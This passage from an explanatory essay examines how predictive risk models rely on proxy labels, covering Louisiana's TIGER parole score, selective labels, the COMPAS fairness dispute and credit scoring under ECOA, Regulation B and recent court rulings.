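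Models trained on more data tended to do better in the worst groups of both test sets, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. Sarridis and colleagues also attribute much of the improvement to careful data selection. Models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% in the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But models trained on a filtered collection of about a billion images averaged 62.0%, the same as models trained on an unfiltered collection of that size from the same source. Models trained on two other curated datasets averaged below 50%. Because different kinds of model used different datasets, these averages can't isolate the effect of curation.

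The 194 models had at most 3.6 billion parameters each, and they do a simpler job than the models that people now talk to. No comparable study has tested the effect of size on conversational models, but the results on missing images give little reason to expect that making them larger will be enough to solve the problem. Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes described nonexistent pictures more often than older ones did.

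## Parole: predicting rearrest in place of danger

The repairs for shortcuts all try to bring a model closer to its labels, but in parole the label is itself a proxy for danger. Parole lets a prisoner leave before the end of a sentence and live under supervision, usually after a hearing before a board. The board wants to know whether the prisoner would hurt anyone. Because no file contains that fact, risk tools predict recorded events instead, such as a new arrest or a return to prison.

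### From prison records to a risk level

Louisiana gives a risk score more power over parole than any other state does. The score comes from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which the state's corrections department built with researchers at Louisiana State University. The developers had 15 years of data on what happened to more than 100,000 people after they left the state's prisons, according to LSU's web article *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). TIGER's inputs include a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations (returns to prison for breaking the terms of release), according to an April 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News.

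The LSU article measures recidivism as a return to prison within five years. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections counts a return whether the person committed a new crime or only violated the conditions of release. Under that definition, a man who robs a shop and a man who keeps missing his curfew can get the same label, while a robber whom nobody catches counts as a success. The label also depends on how strict officials are. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 96 revocations after a hearing in 2024 and 195 in 2025. A model trained on those years would treat the increase as a rise in risk, even if parolees behaved no worse and the board had become stricter.

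Policing can distort an arrest label in the same way. Suppose that 30% of the people who return to each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime, and that police catch half of the offenders in the first and four fifths in the second. The rearrest rates will be 15% and 24%. A model that learns this difference will predict arrests correctly but wrongly rate people in the second neighborhood as more dangerous, and a test on held-out records won't reveal the error. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people but that police arrest them more often, because they patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily. Those arrests then go into the records used for later scores. Nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are Black.

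A risk tool converts its inputs into points or a probability, then uses cut-offs to sort people into low, moderate and high risk. If a tool calls anyone with less than a 25% chance of return low risk, prisoners at 24% and 26% get different levels even though their risks are practically the same, and 74 of every 100 people at 26% would not return. Data can help estimate the percentages, but where to put the cut-off depends on what happens to the people on each side of it, and in Louisiana that has changed. TIGER's makers wanted to find out who needed addiction counseling, therapy or job training, so a mistaken "moderate" might have led the state to provide a few unnecessary classes. Since August 2024, a prisoner mistakenly rated moderate has been denied a parole hearing.

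The LSU article reports an accuracy of "at least 80%" for TIGER, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced, but gives no method. The state's five-year return rate was between 42% and 47% in those years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right 53% to 58% of the time. An accuracy of 80% would be a big improvement on that. But accuracy is normally the share of yes-or-no predictions that are right, and TIGER has three levels, so the figure depends on how its makers counted people in the middle level.

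The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Award Information* describes a federal grant of $999,986 in 2017 for a project that would include a "methodologically rigorous independent evaluation" of how well TIGER predicts. No results from that evaluation appear to be public. LSU writes that researchers keep validating and adjusting the tool, but the one researcher it names also works with the corrections department. State law requires a "validated" instrument that the department's secretary approves, but the parole statute sets no minimum accuracy. Hamilton et al. (2024) complain that providers of risk tools too often present validation figures as if they would hold in any jurisdiction. That criticism applies less to TIGER than to most such tools, because its makers used Louisiana's own records.

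### Why a past revocation predicts a return

TIGER's formula may be quite simple. According to the LSU article, newer versions that treat men and women separately use logistic regression. If the original works similarly, TIGER is much like the lender's scorecard, except that prisoners can't see the points. Calvin Alexander, whose case ProPublica followed, told its reporters that "we have no idea of how they come up with these scores". Publishing the weights would show him how the scores are calculated, but it wouldn't explain why a past revocation predicts another return to prison.

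A man who went back to prison for drinking may have an untreated addiction, which is a reason to offer treatment. Or he may have had a strict officer and a long list of conditions, and will break one of them again if he gets the same list, which is a reason to shorten it. Or he may have had nowhere stable to live, which is a reason to find him a home. All three explanations could produce the same weight in the formula. The weight on work history is also ambiguous. Job training will help if unemployment leads people into crime, but will do much less if illness or addiction causes both unemployment and crime.

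Rhett Covington, an assistant secretary of the corrections department, told LSU that heavy supervision makes low-risk people more likely to fail because it takes them away from their jobs. If he is right, revocations partly measure the effect of supervision. The 2017 grant was a chance to learn more about what helps, because TIGER assessments and individual re-entry plans were to go to randomly selected prisoners.

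A correlation can be good enough to predict what a prisoner would do if released, so deciding whether to release him seems to need less knowledge than deciding how to help him. But for some prisoners, a low-risk requirement only postpones release. The parole board's annual report describes prisoners whose scores bar them from a hearing but who will still leave on "good-time" release, which the law makes mandatory after a reduction in the sentence. Holding them longer prevents whatever crimes they would have committed in the meantime. Whether it also makes them less dangerous, or more so after extra years away from work and family, is a causal question that can't be answered from the score.

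### How Louisiana made the score a condition of parole

TIGER grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations, and a $1.75 million federal grant paid for it. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer and one of its creators, told ProPublica that the prisons would "flood" the highest-risk people with services. The state began to use the scores in parole decisions in 2018. At that stage good scores also helped prisoners get out, and students at LSU's parole clinic cited them when they argued for clients. LSU partly credited TIGER for the fall in the state's prison population from more than 35,000 to fewer than 27,000. TIGER's contribution is hard to know because a 2017 law had also made more people eligible for parole.

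Board members could disagree with the score. Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for carrying a gun and drug offenses, came before the board in 2021 with a moderate rating and two past revocations. His warden praised the work he had done on his addiction. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, Allen said he thought it was, and the board voted unanimously to parole him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole. His case shows that the board could add information such as the warden's account, but it does not prove the score was wrong, since a moderate rating is consistent with success.

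The legislature took away that discretion in 2024. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), a prisoner needs a low-risk rating to get parole from August 1 of that year. The current statute, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, lists the rating as one of five conditions, so ProPublica slightly overstates its role in calling the score the "sole" measure of eligibility. The other four conditions are three years without a major disciplinary offense, 100 hours of pre-release programming where the prison offers it, any necessary drug treatment, and a course in literacy, basic education or job skills (or a high school equivalency certificate). Prisoners can work towards these four, but according to ProPublica, TIGER gives no credit for anything they do in prison to rehabilitate themselves.

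A separate law, the Louisiana Legislature's *§574.22. Parole ineligibility* (2024), ended parole for most offenses committed on or after the same date, so the score mainly governs older cases. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024), a September policy, still provides for "meaningful consideration" of every eligible inmate. It lists risk assessment last among eight factors to weigh, but the board never weighs those factors for a prisoner with a moderate score.

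Alexander was one of them. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes, and had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, he learned by letter that his moderate rating made him ineligible. The score weighs revocations heavily, and he had one in a 1994 drug case for drinking and staying out after curfew. Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but his hearing was three years earlier.

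About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings when ProPublica reported on the law, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the board canceled at least 70 hearings because of scores. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The board's annual report shows a small recovery in 2025, to 114 paroles, or an average of 9.5 a month.

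TIGER can't account for the whole drop. In a January 2026 follow-up, ProPublica compared Governor Jeff Landry's first two years with the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714 and paroles from 858 to 185. If the board had kept granting parole in 48% of hearings, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles. So roughly three quarters of the fall in paroles came from holding fewer hearings and one quarter from denying parole more often. The stricter disciplinary rule also reduced hearings, and the board's director, Francis Abbott, points out that the people who became eligible in 2017 had mostly left by then.

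The state now uses the score to screen who reaches a hearing, but a more skeptical board still decides who gets parole. After the law took effect, everyone who reached a hearing was supposed to be low-risk, so a board that cared only about risk should have approved a larger share. The approval rate was lower, but Landry had appointed five of the seven members, the law had widened the requirement for a unanimous vote, and Abbott says that more of the remaining cases involve violent or sexual crimes.

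State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said it would make the system more efficient by clearing out hopeless applications. The board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Keeping a person in a state prison costs about $37,000 a year, and parole supervision costs about $2,200. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the rule may break the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the fact, because prisoners like Alexander could expect a chance of parole when a judge sentenced them. No court appears to have ruled on this. The condition was still in the statute after the legislature amended it in 2025. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that lawmakers have since passed a corrections budget of $816.8 million for the coming fiscal year.

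Other states use risk scores more loosely. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) surveyed 35 states for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration. It found that most parole boards consider a risk score but often depart from it, usually to keep someone in prison. Hawaii does roughly the reverse of Louisiana. Its board must grant parole to a person rated low-risk unless it can show good cause or the case meets certain exceptions.

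### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

Any attempt to check a parole score runs into missing data. The records show what happened to people who got out, and they cannot show what the others would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem: the outcome exists only for people who received one of the possible decisions. (Lenders have it too, since they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.)

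Imagine 1,000 prisoners who are eligible for parole. The board releases 600, and police rearrest 180 of them, or 30%. How many of the 1,000 would police have rearrested if everyone had gone free? Call the unknown rate among the other 400 $q$. The overall rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times q = 0.18 + 0.4\,q.$$

If none of the 400 would have been rearrested, the overall rate is 18%, and if all of them would have been, it is 58%. The records are consistent with every value in between. Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't narrow the range, because its width equals the share of people who stayed in prison. Narrowing it requires an added assumption. If $q$ is no lower than the 30% among those released and no higher than 60%, the overall rate lies between 30% and 42%. That assumption seems reasonable if the board is at all competent, but the data can't confirm it.

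The range gets very wide when a parole board is strict. Louisiana's board granted parole to 114 of the 391 people whose cases it decided in 2025. Suppose 23% of those 114 go back to prison within five years, which is the board's figure for earlier parolees. If all 391 had been released, the rate could be anything from about 7% to 78%.

A model can partly fill the gap by assuming that prisoners with the same inputs carry the same risk, whether or not they were released. But board members have information that is missing from the inputs, such as a hostile family or a convincing plan for work. If they use it well, the people they refuse will be riskier than the people they release with identical scores, and a model trained on those released will underestimate the risk of those refused. This bias should be smaller in TIGER than in a model trained only on parolees, because TIGER's data also cover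 people who left prison by other routes.

Still, people convicted of some crimes are rarely released. Nordyke told LSU that in 15 years of data nobody released after a second-degree murder conviction had returned to prison, and concluded that a family choosing a neighbor should "pick the murderer" over a drug user or a drunk driver. That may be good advice if the state has already released the murderer. Andrew Hundley, whom LSU profiles, got a sentence of life without parole for second-degree murder at 15, and a board could consider him only after constitutional law changed. People who get through such a process are probably much safer than those who don't, so their record doesn't show what would happen if everyone with that conviction were released.

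Both sides in Louisiana make a version of this mistake. Within five years, 22.2% of parolees return to prison, compared with 40.3% of people who serve out their sentences. ProPublica cites these figures against Landry's claim that early release sends dangerous people home. The board writes that a similar gap "underscores the value of structured review and supervised release". Parole may well help people stay out of prison, but a board that chose the safest applicants would produce a gap even if it gave them no help. The figures don't separate the effect of parole from the effect of selection.

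### The case for using scores

If parole boards choose badly whom to release, risk scores could get more people out of prison. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* tested this on the New York State Parole Board. The researchers combined several machine-learning methods to predict whether people paroled from 2012 to 2015 would be arrested within three years, either for any offense or for a violent felony. They then ranked prisoners by predicted risk and estimated what would have happened if the board had released the lowest-risk people first. By what they call a conservative estimate, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the rate of arrests, either overall or for violent felonies, while also eliminating racial disparities in release.

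An invented example shows how a board could release more people without raising the arrest rate. Suppose it releases 300 of 1,000 applicants, and police arrest 60 of them, or 20%. Some of the 300 had a 50% risk of arrest, while many of the 700 still in prison have a risk of 5%. Swapping these two groups lowers the arrest rate, and the board can then release more people until the rate returns to 20%, which might take until it has released 650. But 20% of 650 is 130 arrests, up from 60, so a state that adopted the policy would still see more parolees arrested, at least at first, and a governor might find that difficult to defend.

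The estimate depends on predictions for people the board refused to release, and no data show whether they would have been rearrested if released then. The researchers dealt with this in several ways, including checking the predictions against people who had been denied parole and later left when their sentences expired. This is a much better test than assuming that refused prisoners resemble released ones, because it uses the refused prisoners' actual arrests. But these people were older by the time they left, and people tend to commit fewer crimes as they age, so their records may understate the risk of rearrest if they had been paroled earlier.

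Parole may have purposes other than preventing crime. Wang found that boards in all 35 states must consider the seriousness of the crime, the applicant's criminal history or both, so a board that refuses a low-risk prisoner because of what he did is not necessarily bad at predicting. The New York study estimates what is lost through such decisions, and people who think punishment should reflect the crime may accept that loss. If boards should decide on risk, however, the result is a strong argument for giving them a score. It offers much less support for Louisiana's rule, which uses the score only to refuse people and leaves the board free to turn down everyone else.

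### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about risk scores concerned their fairness. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used for people awaiting trial. It compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 with their new charges over the next two years. Of those rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again, but only 20% of the people predicted to commit violent crimes did so. Overall accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. It also gave low scores more often to white defendants who went on to reoffend than to Black defendants who did.

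Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the analysis. Its main reply was that similar shares of Black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again, so a given score meant about the same thing for both races. Judges have a good reason to want this property, called calibration, because without it they would have to interpret a score of seven differently depending on the defendant's race.

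Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose that 500 people in one group of 1,000 will be rearrested, and 300 in another group of the same size. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags will be rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
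| Will not be rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

A flag means the same thing in either group, yet an innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to get one. No flaw in the formula is needed to produce the difference. If $p$ is the share of a group that will be rearrested, $v$ the share of flags that are right and $s$ the share of future arrests that the tool catches, then the false-flag rate has to be

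$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot s.$$

When the base rate $p$ differs between groups and the tool makes mistakes, $v$, $s$ and the false-flag rate can't all be equal across groups. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result soon after the dispute began, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related one for scores in general. A state therefore has to choose which kind of equality it wants, even if the tool's formula is public.

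The proofs take the labels as given, so $p$ is the rate of rearrest. If police catch a larger share of offenders in group A, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that is perfectly calibrated for arrests will overstate how much crime group A commits. Northpointe's defense would then show that the tool treats people equally with respect to rearrest, but leave open whether it does so with respect to danger.

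### Michigan's 30%

States continue to adopt new tools on thin public evidence. In November, Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan would start testing a new way to assign security levels at selected men's prisons on December 1, 2026. The state developed the tool with Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for corrections agencies. The tool uses continuously updated data instead of information collected at scheduled reviews. It predicts violence inside prison, so it has no direct role in parole. Michigan does not call the tool AI, although Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI.

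The state expects predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate, but its announcement does not explain where the figure comes from. It could mean that the system will identify 26 of every 100 prisoners who become violent where the old one identified 20, or that the share of wrong predictions will fall from 10% to 7%, which would be a very different improvement. Michigan plans to use the pilot to measure performance before it decides whether to expand the system. Louisiana's legislature did not do this before it changed TIGER's purpose. But Michigan's measurement will also have a selective labels problem. A prisoner under the tightest security has few chances to attack anyone, so a year without violence there doesn't show how he would have behaved at a lower security level.

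## Lending: proxies, missing outcomes and the duty to give reasons

A lender's label is closer to what it wants to predict than a parole board's is. Rearrest depends partly on where the police patrol, but a missed loan payment is recorded wherever the borrower lives. But many lenders rely on a credit score that another company designed for a broader purpose. VantageScore, a widely used American score, predicts whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on an existing obligation. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among young adults, the most common delinquencies were phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to debt collectors, followed by medical bills. Mortgages, car loans and credit cards made up a much smaller share. An unpaid phone bill can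 therefore count against somebody who applies for a mortgage a few years later.

### From application to price

A model turns an applicant's credit file, income and debts into a probability of default, $p$. If a repaid loan earns the lender $g$ and a default costs it $L$, lending pays on average when $(1-p)\,g > p\,L$, which means

$$p < \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

If a default costs twenty times what a good loan earns, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

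A lender can charge riskier applicants more instead of refusing them. Suppose it pays 4% for the money it lends for a year and recovers 40% of the loan after a default. To break even, it must charge 5.3% interest to borrowers with a 2% risk of default and 11.1% to those with a 10% risk. An applicant whose risk the model overstates may therefore get the loan but pay too much interest every month. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an American online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The platform aimed to earn a higher return on riskier loans, rather than only break even on them.

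### How a model infers sex from other inputs

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids American lenders from discriminating by sex, and Congress added race and other characteristics in 1976. Lenders therefore leave these out of their models, but other inputs can stand in for them.

Suppose that half of the applicants are men, and that 6% of men and 4% of women default. The model's inputs include each applicant's trade, phone model and favorite shop, but not their sex. Each of these three inputs matches the usual pattern for the applicant's sex in 80% of cases. Among applicants of the same sex, the three inputs are unrelated to default and independent of each other. By Bayes' rule, each input that points to a man multiplies the odds that the applicant is male by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

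| Inputs that point to a man | Chance that the applicant is a man | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | 5.97% |
| 2 | 80% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 4.4% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 4.03% |

With a cut-off of 4.8%, the lender refuses everyone with two or three such inputs, or 89.6% of men and 10.4% of women. Nobody designed the model to do this, but training gave weight to the three inputs because they reduced the model's errors, as it did with the phone field in the earlier example. Removing one input wouldn't help much, because when the other two agree they still identify the applicant's sex 94% of the time. The refused women have a 4% risk, which is below the cut-off, so the lender turns away customers it would want.

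The choice of shop predicts default only because it is a proxy for sex. Customers of the "men's" shop default more often overall, at 5.6% against 4.4%, but among men the rate is 6% wherever they shop. An input that measures ability to pay, such as debt payments as a share of income, would still separate good risks from bad ones among people of the same sex, even if one sex had heavier debts on average.

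Many real inputs do some of each. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that covered one such input, the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state's attorney general said the input had led to worse approval rates and loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. She also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants without a green card, and to refusal letters that gave inaccurate reasons. A college's default rate probably reflects what its graduates earn, so it may well predict default even among students of the same race. But if a lender already knows an applicant's own income and debts, the rate may add little beyond information about who else went to that college. The settlement did not establish how much the input helped Earnest predict ability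 to pay.

Checking an input this way requires knowing each applicant's race or sex. American lenders generally may not collect that information except for mortgages, so they and their regulators estimate it from names and addresses.

### What researchers have measured

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of machine learning in American mortgages, predicted defaults with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning, then compared the results across racial groups. According to the summary in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), machine learning widened the disparities in credit outcomes both between and within groups, mainly because it could fit more complicated relationships, not because any input acted as a proxy for race.

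An invented example shows how that can happen. Borrowers with low, medium and high debts default at rates of 4%, 6% and 14%, and there are 400 of each. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 3%, 8% and 13%, while a flexible model predicts all three correctly. Group A has 150 borrowers with low debts, 300 with medium debts and 150 with high debts. Group B has 250, 100 and 250. The straight line gives both groups an average risk of 8%. The flexible model gives group A 7.5% and group B 8.5%, which are their true rates. Switching to the flexible model therefore makes group B pay more on average, even though it is more accurate for everybody. Deleting proxies would not change this, because the only input is debt.

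Fuster's team wrote in a summary for VoxEU, an economics site, that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, but that its unequal effects showed up in borrowers' interest rates. Other results are also mixed. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a 2021 study of a large British dataset, in which machine learning predicted better than traditional scorecards without systematically making outcomes less fair. Robert Bartlett and three co-authors found in 2022 that algorithmic mortgage lenders still charged Black and Latino borrowers higher rates, though the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders.

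For many people the data are a bigger problem than the model. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined the credit records of 50 million Americans with property and marketing data. They measured how well an older VantageScore ranked mortgage applicants who later defaulted as riskier than those who didn't. The score was 7% to 9% worse at this for minority and low-income applicants. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving minority borrowers more weight in training made much difference. Differences in the credit files, such as how many loans and years of history they contained, explained about half of the gap. People with short files were especially hard to assess if they had one or two blemishes, according to an account of the study by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

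Uncertainty alone can get people refused loans. Take 1,000 applicants with thin credit files, half with a 2% risk of default and half with an 8% risk. A lender that can't tell them apart has to treat them all as 5% risks. If its cut-off is 4.8%, it refuses everyone, though with better records it could lend to the 500 low-risk applicants. A thin file can also help, because if the average risk were 4.5%, the lender would accept everyone, including the high-risk applicants. Blattner and Nelson used a model of the mortgage market to estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nobody has yet tested this estimate by making the scores equally precise in practice.

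The newest studies complicate the common assumption that scores understate Black borrowers' reliability. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 loans from 2019. If a lender prices risk accurately and doesn't demand a premium for taking it, every group's loans should earn about the same return. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. Relative to their risk, then, Black borrowers and men got cheap loans, and women paid too much.

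The platform would not share its risk score, so the team trained a substitute model on the same inputs, without race or sex. The substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Even with all of the lender's data, it did not capture race and sex indirectly well enough to account for the remaining differences in default. Adding estimates of race and sex corrected the errors, but doing so in practice would have been illegal, and would have lowered approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their interest rates by 0.8 points. The audit covers one lender, relies on guesses about each borrower's race, and can't detect discrimination in who gets a loan.

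Bakker and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger population. Of people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black individuals fell seriously behind on payments in the next four years, compared with 47% of white individuals. People from poor families also did worse than people from rich families with the same score. VantageScore's own analysis had found no such racial bias, but the company had guessed people's race from their ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and showed that guessing race was the main reason for it. Blattner and Nelson also found no such bias among mortgage applicants, who are a more select group.

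A different definition of bias reverses the conclusion, much as in the COMPAS dispute. Among people with the same later repayment record, Black individuals had started with lower scores. So a Black borrower who was going to repay had more difficulty showing this to a lender, even though the score overestimated Black borrowers' creditworthiness on average.

Nobody has fully explained why the differences in repayment exist. Bakker and colleagues calculate that income and wealth account for at most 10% to 35% of them. They also compared children who moved at different ages, and attribute at least half of the differences between hometowns to growing up there. Most of that effect remains among people with the same adult income. They suspect that children absorb local habits with money, but call this suggestive.

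### Applicants who never get a loan

Like parole boards, lenders see outcomes only for the people they accepted. Blattner and Nelson point out that this can perpetuate itself, because a person who can't get credit doesn't build the credit history that would help with the next application.

Lenders usually fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants with methods called reject inference. In the simplest version, a lender fits a model to the loans it made, predicts what the refused applicants would have done, and adds those predictions to the training data as if they were real outcomes. This makes the dataset bigger but adds no information about the refused applicants. Another version assumes that refused applicants would default more often than accepted ones with the same score, perhaps 50% more often. That may be sensible, but the lender's data can't confirm it.

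A rejected applicant's other loans can provide evidence of whether they would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson checked whether people who failed to get a mortgage later defaulted on something else, such as a car loan. Among approved borrowers, default on other loans predicted mortgage default well. The researchers also used the fact that banks lend more freely just before examinations of how well they serve their local communities. The extra borrowers show how people just below the usual cut-off repay. But neither method helps much with people who are far below the cut-off and have no other loans.

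A lender could also accept a few of those people at random. Suppose a repaid loan earns $200 and a default costs $4,000, and the lender accepts 200 applicants it would normally refuse. If 24 of them default, it loses $60,800 and learns that the group's default rate is probably between 7.5% and 16.5%, so it was right to refuse them. If only 6 default, it makes $14,800 and has found profitable customers it had been turning away.

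### What a refused applicant learns

Under ECOA and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal and must either give the main reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and the ones the lender actually used, so a letter that mentions only a low score isn't enough. Official commentary on the regulation advises against listing more than four reasons. It also allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

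Lenders usually attach a standard phrase, or reason code, to each input, and send rejected applicants the phrases for the inputs that lowered their scores the most. Even with a simple scorecard, which inputs those are depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The commentary accepts a comparison with either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for time in the job and 15 for low card balances. Applicants who only just passed average 20 on each, so time in the job is the main reason, with a shortfall of 10 points against 5. All applicants average 22 and 35, so by that comparison card balances are the main reason, with a shortfall of 20 points against 12.

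Complex models create a further problem because the effect of one input can depend on another. Imagine a model that starts at a 2% risk of default, then adds 6 percentage points if the applicant has high card balances, a new job or both, and 2 points for a recent application for credit elsewhere. An applicant with all three has a risk of 10%. One way to find the reasons is to change each input back to normal separately and see how far the risk falls. Changing only the balances or only the job makes no difference, because the other still adds the 6 points. Removing the recent application cuts the risk by 2 points, so it is the only reason this method finds.

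Another popular method, Shapley values, starts from a typical applicant, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages the points each input adds. High balances add 6 points in the half of the orders where they come before the new job and nothing in the other half, so they average 3. The new job also averages 3, and the recent application averages 2. This method would rank the balances and the job first.

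Both calculations describe the model correctly, but the first is poor advice. Without the recent application, the applicant would still have a risk of 8% and be refused again. The risk would fall to 4%, below the cut-off, only with both lower balances and more time in the job. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, also cites work by Berk Ustun and others showing that people with low incomes, less education and more debt face higher barriers to reversing a refusal.

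European law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. Had the court agreed, the bank might have owed applicants an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

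The court said more about the explanation in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, and that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used the data. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The court suggested that it might be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result. That kind of explanation would be more useful to the applicant with the new job than either list of reasons, if it considered changes to two inputs at once.

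### The 2026 change to Regulation B

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also let people challenge a lending practice because of its results. Under this "effects test", or disparate-impact liability, a practice that treated everyone alike on paper could be illegal if it harmed one group disproportionately. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice would meet equally well. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as such a need. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes most of these rules, abolished the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule it published on April 22 that took effect on July 21.

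The bureau argues mainly from ECOA's wording. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. ECOA has no such phrase, and the original regulation relied entirely on congressional reports. The bureau also worries that fear of these claims leads lenders to consider race when writing policies and discourages them from trying new ideas that could widen access to credit.

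Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in the 1971 employment case that established the effects test, and that a Senate report on ECOA cited the case as a guide. Congress amended the law several times afterwards without removing the test. Another good argument from commenters was that in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, even though that section, like ECOA, has no phrase about consequences. The bureau replies that this section sits alongside an exemption that would be pointless without such claims. That is a real difference, but it means the missing phrase can't settle the matter by itself.

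The new commentary still bans neutral criteria that act as proxies if somebody "designed or applied" them with the intention of favoring or harming a group. That would cover a manager who picked the trade, phone and shop inputs to exclude men. The ban is much harder to apply to a model that learned the same pattern in training, because nobody intended it. It might apply to a lender that discovered the pattern and kept the model, but the courts would have to decide whether knowing about the pattern was enough to count as intention.

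NCLC says disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other loans secured on homes, although the housing department proposed in January to repeal its own regulation on them. Applicants for credit cards, car loans and personal loans now depend largely on state law for this protection. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may still prohibit disparate impact, and Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May. The bureau did not change lenders' duty to give reasons for a refusal.

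Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed the first in Washington on May 27. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the organizations must first prove that the rule harms them directly by interfering with their core activities, and that the Alliance says it will lose its work with lenders on disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, and thinks the conservative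 majority may well side with the bureau.

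## Adversarial inputs: how they work, why they exist and what defence costs

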